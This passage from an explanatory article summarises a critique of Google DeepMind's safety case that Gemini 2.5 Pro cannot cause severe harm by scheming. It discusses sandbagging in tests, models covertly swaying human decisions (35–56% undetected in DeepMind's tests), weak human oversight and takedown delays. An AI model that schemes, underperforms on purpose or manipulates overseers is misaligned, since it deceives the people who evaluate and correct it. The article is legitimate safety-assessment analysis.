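The first is that the test results cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It combines the doubts about sandbagging, narrow tests and overlapping results with a more general one. Safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and the reviewers argue that testing a system from the outside cannot demonstrate this. By the formula for a clean record, demonstrating it would take about three billion representative tests without a failure, while the eleven awareness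 tasks amount to 550 attempts. The reviewers base this argument partly on *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which applies lessons from critical systems such as aircraft flight control.

The second challenges the reliance on human oversight. The original paper does not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. People who check automated work also grow tired, trust it too much and run short of time. Some of the best evidence for this counter-case comes from Google DeepMind's own tests, in which current models swayed human decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of attempts.

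The third is that no set of test scores would be enough, because a safe deployment also depends on how the organisation works. A developer has to control changes between versions, protect the testing software from the model under test, give someone the authority to stop a release and employ competent safety staff. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of frontier AI safety cases in general. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. They argue that too many AI safety cases rely on the developer having found no problem just before release.

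These counter-cases are easier to sustain than the case they attack. The first has six sub-arguments, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The sub-argument about the limits of outside testing would apply to almost any AI safety case built on test scores, even one with excellent tests. It is a good reason not to treat such a case as proof, but it doesn't help distinguish a strong set of tests from a weak one. The objections about overlapping tasks and scarce human baselines are more useful for that, because Google DeepMind could fix those problems.

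### What can be said for the developers

Weak support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming is not evidence that it could. The reviewers did not show that it could, and they did not set out to. An outside group that tested an early version of the model in 2025 also judged it incapable of causing catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed, although the group thought minor harms were possible.

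The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for one. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company later described this area of its work as exploratory. If Phuong and colleagues meant the paper mainly as research, the missing hazard logs and risk targets are less of a failing. The reviewers call the paper unusually open about its structure and limits, and they could not have written their review if the company had kept the paper private.

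Their only contact with the company was a clarification of the top claim before they began and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. Some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published paper. They write that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of reconstructing it.

The review team's ratings need the same caution as the tests. Two people weighed the evidence, and the review includes no measure of how closely they agreed. They found the exercise useful for thinking through the evidence but did not find its outputs directly useful. The team set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This guards against the developers' confirmation bias but may introduce the opposite bias. One of the six team members, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, the method they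 used to judge the case. This gives the team expertise in the method, but some of its complaints, such as the absence of particular connecting arguments, matter mainly to people who have already adopted Assurance 2.0.

The reviewers consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest comparison to their own. The most recent, from March 2026, covers Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. They note limited contact with the developer as one difference between METR's work and theirs. More contact can clear up misunderstandings and give reviewers access to unpublished evidence, but it also makes them more dependent on what the developer chooses to show them.

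### Later use of the case

Barrett and Bloomfield, with a mostly different team, reused the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). In their hypothetical example, a company whose robots work alongside people wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company's safety case includes Google DeepMind's as a component, much as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety case for its brakes.

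Barrett and colleagues replaced the oversight argument when they moved to the robot company. The new argument included a claim about taking the AI down if something went wrong, which raised three new doubts about timing. The company might respond too slowly after it detects a problem, the AI might become more capable while the claim is still meant to hold, and faulty code might already be inside robots that customers have bought.

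They left the branch with the test results undeveloped, so this second use adds no evidence about what the model can do. Companies that buy access to a model would also need that evidence, but they cannot easily run such tests themselves. Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build on.

Google DeepMind has continued to use the tests. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported success on three of the eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks, although the same report refers to five stealth tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also succeeded at least once on three awareness tasks, so there was no progress on these if the company counted successes in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that the company reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro but considered the model too inconsistent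 to reach its threshold, and complains that it gave no details. Inconsistency is only partly reassuring, because a model that usually fails may still succeed occasionally if it has thousands of opportunities.

### What developers require of a safety case

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note, but Google DeepMind has not said how much doubt about misalignment it would accept. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, describes the capability levels for this risk as illustrative and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. According to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, this is because the research is too new. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 April 2026, places stealth and situational awareness in a "Tracked Capability Level", separate from the critical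 levels for AI research and development.

The reviewers would also require developers to state which decision a case supports, which version and setting it covers, what counts as severe harm, and which parts of the argument are weakest. For tests, they ask for the prompts, tools, pass marks and human baselines, an explanation of why the tasks represent real use, and an account of what the testers did about sandbagging. Developers should estimate the risk from any remaining defeater and give a reason for accepting that risk.

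They also want every case to state what would make it no longer valid. Developers are trying to improve planning, creativity and awareness of context because these make a model more useful. An inability case depends on the model lacking abilities that overlap with these, so the developer's ordinary work will tend to invalidate it.
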